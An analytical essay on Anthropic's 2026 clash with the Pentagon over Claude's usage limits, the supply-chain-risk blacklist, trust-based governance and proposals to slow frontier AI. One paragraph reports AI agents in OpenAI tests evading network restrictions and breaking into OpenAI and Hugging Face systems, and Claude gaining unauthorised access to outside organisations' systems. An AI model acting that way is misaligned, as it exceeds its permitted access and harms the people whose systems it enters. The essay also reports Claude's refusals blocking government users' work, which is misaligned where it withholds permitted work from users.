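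The appeals ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

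### The supplier as a security risk

The majority argued that the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would work when soldiers depended on it, because a developer decides during training what its model will refuse to do. Anthropic admits that it builds such restrictions into Claude, and they had stopped government users' tasks more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in a military operation abroad. According to the New York Post's *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority called the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" deeply sobering.

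Lin had found little evidence of this danger. The refusals that government lawyers most often cited happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had apparently questioned Claude's use in the operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object. Anthropic cannot read military users' prompts, or alter or switch off a model the Pentagon has already installed. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

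By the summer, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but it still feared that Anthropic would secretly change a future model to reflect its own moral judgements before delivering it. Any developer could do this in theory, but Anthropic stood out because it had shown it had principles it would not give up for a customer.

This creates a difficulty for checked governance. Trustees who protect a developer's public purpose might reassure a hospital that the company will behave well under its next chief executive. But a general who disagrees with that purpose has more reason to worry, because the purpose would remain even if the chief executive were replaced. The majority's argument does not depend on Anthropic having a trust, however, and would apply equally to a founder with strong views about weapons.

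Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, supported the Pentagon in the appeal. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot base plans on that technology. CCIA, a technology trade association that had sided with Anthropic, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. If contractors respond by dropping restrictions on how customers use their products, the ruling will have made such restrictions rarer at every kind of developer.

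### Who made the decision

Anthropic's executives appear to have made the decision to refuse. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei exchanged emails with Michael, met Hegseth with Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, and announced the refusal. The court's account mentions no decision by the board and no advice from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Hegseth also blamed Amodei by name and complained about "unelected tech executives".

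The trust could not have imposed the refusal through the board, because the trust's directors did not become a majority until 14 April, nearly seven weeks later. Trustees may have encouraged Amodei in private, but he needed little persuading, having published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" on AI-enabled surveillance and autonomous weapons.

OpenAI also has an outside check, but it announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, the check did not lead OpenAI to refuse a deal. xAI, which Elon Musk controlled, had also reached the Pentagon's internal networks, so the military had willing suppliers both with and without an outside check.

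A founder who shared Amodei's convictions could have refused as he did. The dispute is therefore good evidence of how one chief executive behaves under pressure, but weak evidence about checked governance. The trust might matter more if a future chief executive wanted to give in.

### What Anthropic lost

The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter, about 0.5% of the roughly $4.7 billion that Anthropic earned in the first quarter of 2026. The punishment put much more revenue at risk. Anthropic told the court that if the full restrictions stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and that its 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars".

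The Pentagon cancelled its contracts, and within days the Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies began removing Claude. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about what might happen to them if they stayed. A similar number of OpenAI's customers had approached Anthropic during OpenAI's board crisis. The enquiries do not show how many customers left in either case.

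The total cost is uncertain. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". By September Anthropic was saying the designation had cost it billions. It had an obvious reason to emphasise its losses in a lawsuit, and an injunction from Lin had blocked the broadest restrictions since 26 March. But the designation under the 2018 law remained in force, and some contractors may have avoided Claude because they did not want to follow the litigation.

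### What Anthropic gained

Anthropic's business sales grew strongly during the dispute, and by April more of the American companies that Ramp tracks were paying Anthropic than OpenAI. Some customers may have admired the refusal, but Anthropic also released a strong new model in those months. Ramp's index doesn't account for how much each company spends, so Anthropic's share would have risen even if it had lost several large contractors while gaining thousands of small customers.

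Daily payment records could help separate these causes. Because the blacklist came suddenly, researchers could compare new subscriptions in the weeks before and after 27 February at companies with and without government contracts. A rise only among companies without such contracts would suggest that the refusal attracted customers and that the blacklist deterred those with them. A similar rise in both groups would point to another cause, such as the new model.

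Anthropic won public support. The D.C. Circuit listed 15 outside briefs supporting the company and one supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired military leaders, 149 former judges, a group of investors, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Signing a brief is much easier than changing supplier or employer. Still, the employees were supporting a competitor against a government that buys from their own companies, so the refusal may have helped Anthropic's reputation among people it would like to hire.

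Parts of the government soon wanted Anthropic's technology again. On 7 April the company announced that it would share its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports that month, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, although NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier. Anthropic had kept its two limits, and officials apparently came back because the model was useful.

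In September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said "We trust Anthropic" and explained, "They've done what we asked" (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). By then the company had accepted new obligations to get the export controls on its models lifted. Lutnick was praising obedience, which is almost the opposite of what a commitment is supposed to demonstrate. Michael replied the next day that the Pentagon still considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

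Friction between Amodei and officials had made the dispute worse, Curi reports, and Anthropic gave another co-founder, Tom Brown, a larger role in its dealings with the White House. A founder-controlled company could have made the same change.

### Why firmness did not win better terms

Schelling warned that a commitment is useless if the other side does not know about it. The Pentagon had known about Anthropic's limits for two years, but officials had reasons to think the company would give way. The limits were company policy, and Anthropic had already dropped most of its other limits. According to Michael, its leaders said in December that officials could call in real time to request an exception to one of the two that remained. On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic also withdrew its promise to pause development. An official who noticed might have concluded that the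 company's other promises were negotiable.

Hegseth too had limited his own room to compromise. He had ordered the same term into every AI contract, so he could not exempt Anthropic without inviting other suppliers to ask for exemptions. Both sides had also argued their case in the press, so each would have been embarrassed to retreat. Bargaining theory predicts delay or breakdown when two parties make incompatible commitments. The Pentagon could withstand a breakdown better than most customers because, as Hegseth told Amodei, it had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

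The size of the penalty was a bigger problem for Anthropic. Suppose the loyalty it gained from staff and other customers by keeping the limits was worth $500 million, and a blacklist would cost it $3 billion. Refusing would then make commercial sense only if the chance of a blacklist was below one in six. Hegseth had announced his intention in advance, so the chance was probably much higher. Either Anthropic misjudged him or, as Amodei's statement suggests, it had reasons other than profit.

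The government also weakened its own position. A threat pressures someone only if giving in would remove the danger. Lin concluded from the government's later filings that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic from punishment, because officials said they would still have feared hidden changes to the model. If Amodei had known this, he would have had even less reason to agree.

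A more binding rule could have helped or hurt Anthropic. If dropping the limits had required the trustees' consent, Amodei could have truthfully told Hegseth that he had no power to agree, and threatening him would have achieved less. But Hegseth might then have pressured the trustees, or decided sooner that the company was unsuitable. The rule might also have prevented the compromise that Michael thought was close on 4 March.

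Anthropic kept its limits, and Hegseth chose to exclude the company rather than compel it to supply Claude without them. But Anthropic won no better terms from the Pentagon, and a competitor got the work. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. This argument suggests that the company's commitment had not strengthened its bargaining position.

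Other customers could draw opposite conclusions from the dispute. A bank that fears sudden policy changes could be reassured that Anthropic accepted heavy losses rather than change a policy. But that policy restricted a customer, so a company planning a controversial use of Claude could conclude that Anthropic may not give way to it either.

### The call to slow development

In September 2026 Amodei argued in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their most capable models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Sam Altman agreed and promised the same access at OpenAI, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was right but that developers still had to work out the details.

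The two leaders who promised something specific run the two checked developers. This fits the idea that outside checks make companies more willing to accept further oversight, though four companies are far too few to establish it. Musk could have committed SpaceX almost by himself but only expressed agreement, while Hassabis could not have committed Google without the people who control it.

Permanent evaluators could notice problems that busy staff miss. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised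 access to real organisations' systems. Outside checks on both companies' boards had not prevented any of this. Permanent evaluators might have raised the alarm sooner, but they have no power to stop a test or a release.

### Why Anthropic will not slow down alone

Anthropic will admit evaluators whatever its competitors do, but Mowshowitz reads its S-1 to mean that the rest of the proposal depends on the whole industry. To see why, suppose two developers each get 50 if both race and 60 if both slow down, because the technology is then safer. If only one slows down, it gets 20 and the other gets 80. A developer that committed to slowing down regardless would get 20, because its competitor would race to get 80 instead of 60. It does better by offering to slow down only if the other does, because the competitor must then choose between 60 for slowing down and 50 for racing.

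The competitor must also believe the offer. If it thinks there is a probability *p* that the first developer will keep its word, slowing down is worth 60*p* + 20(1 − *p*), which is more than 50 only if *p* is above 75%. A check that raised *p* from 70% to 80% could therefore make possible an agreement that would benefit both developers. An outside check is more credible here than a founder's promise, because a founder with sole control can change their mind without anyone else's approval.

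Anthropic's record and structure make it harder for the company to claim checked governance as an advantage. It has withdrawn one promise to pause, and its founders and staff can together overrule the trustees. To persuade competitors that it would keep an agreement on the pace of AI development, Anthropic could require the trustees' consent before breaking it, and put that requirement in its charter rather than in a policy.

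One reliable developer would not be enough to make an agreement among rivals hold. If five competitors each have an independent 90% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all five keep it is only 59%. Better governance at Anthropic does not make the others more reliable. Amodei also concedes that the wish to stay ahead of China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down, and he thinks the stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely.

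Financial pressure pushes in the same direction. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years, and the company needs growing revenue to pay for them. They are also binding, which makes a promise to slow down less believable, because keeping it could leave Anthropic paying for computers it does not need.

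Inspection may do more than board structure to build trust between competitors. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites, without giving each other a say in their governments. Developers could likewise let the same evaluators see how much computing power each uses for training, and founder-controlled companies could join on equal terms. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest, as a later step, a contract that gives an outsider the power to halt a developer's work. The access that Amodei and Altman promised does not include that power.
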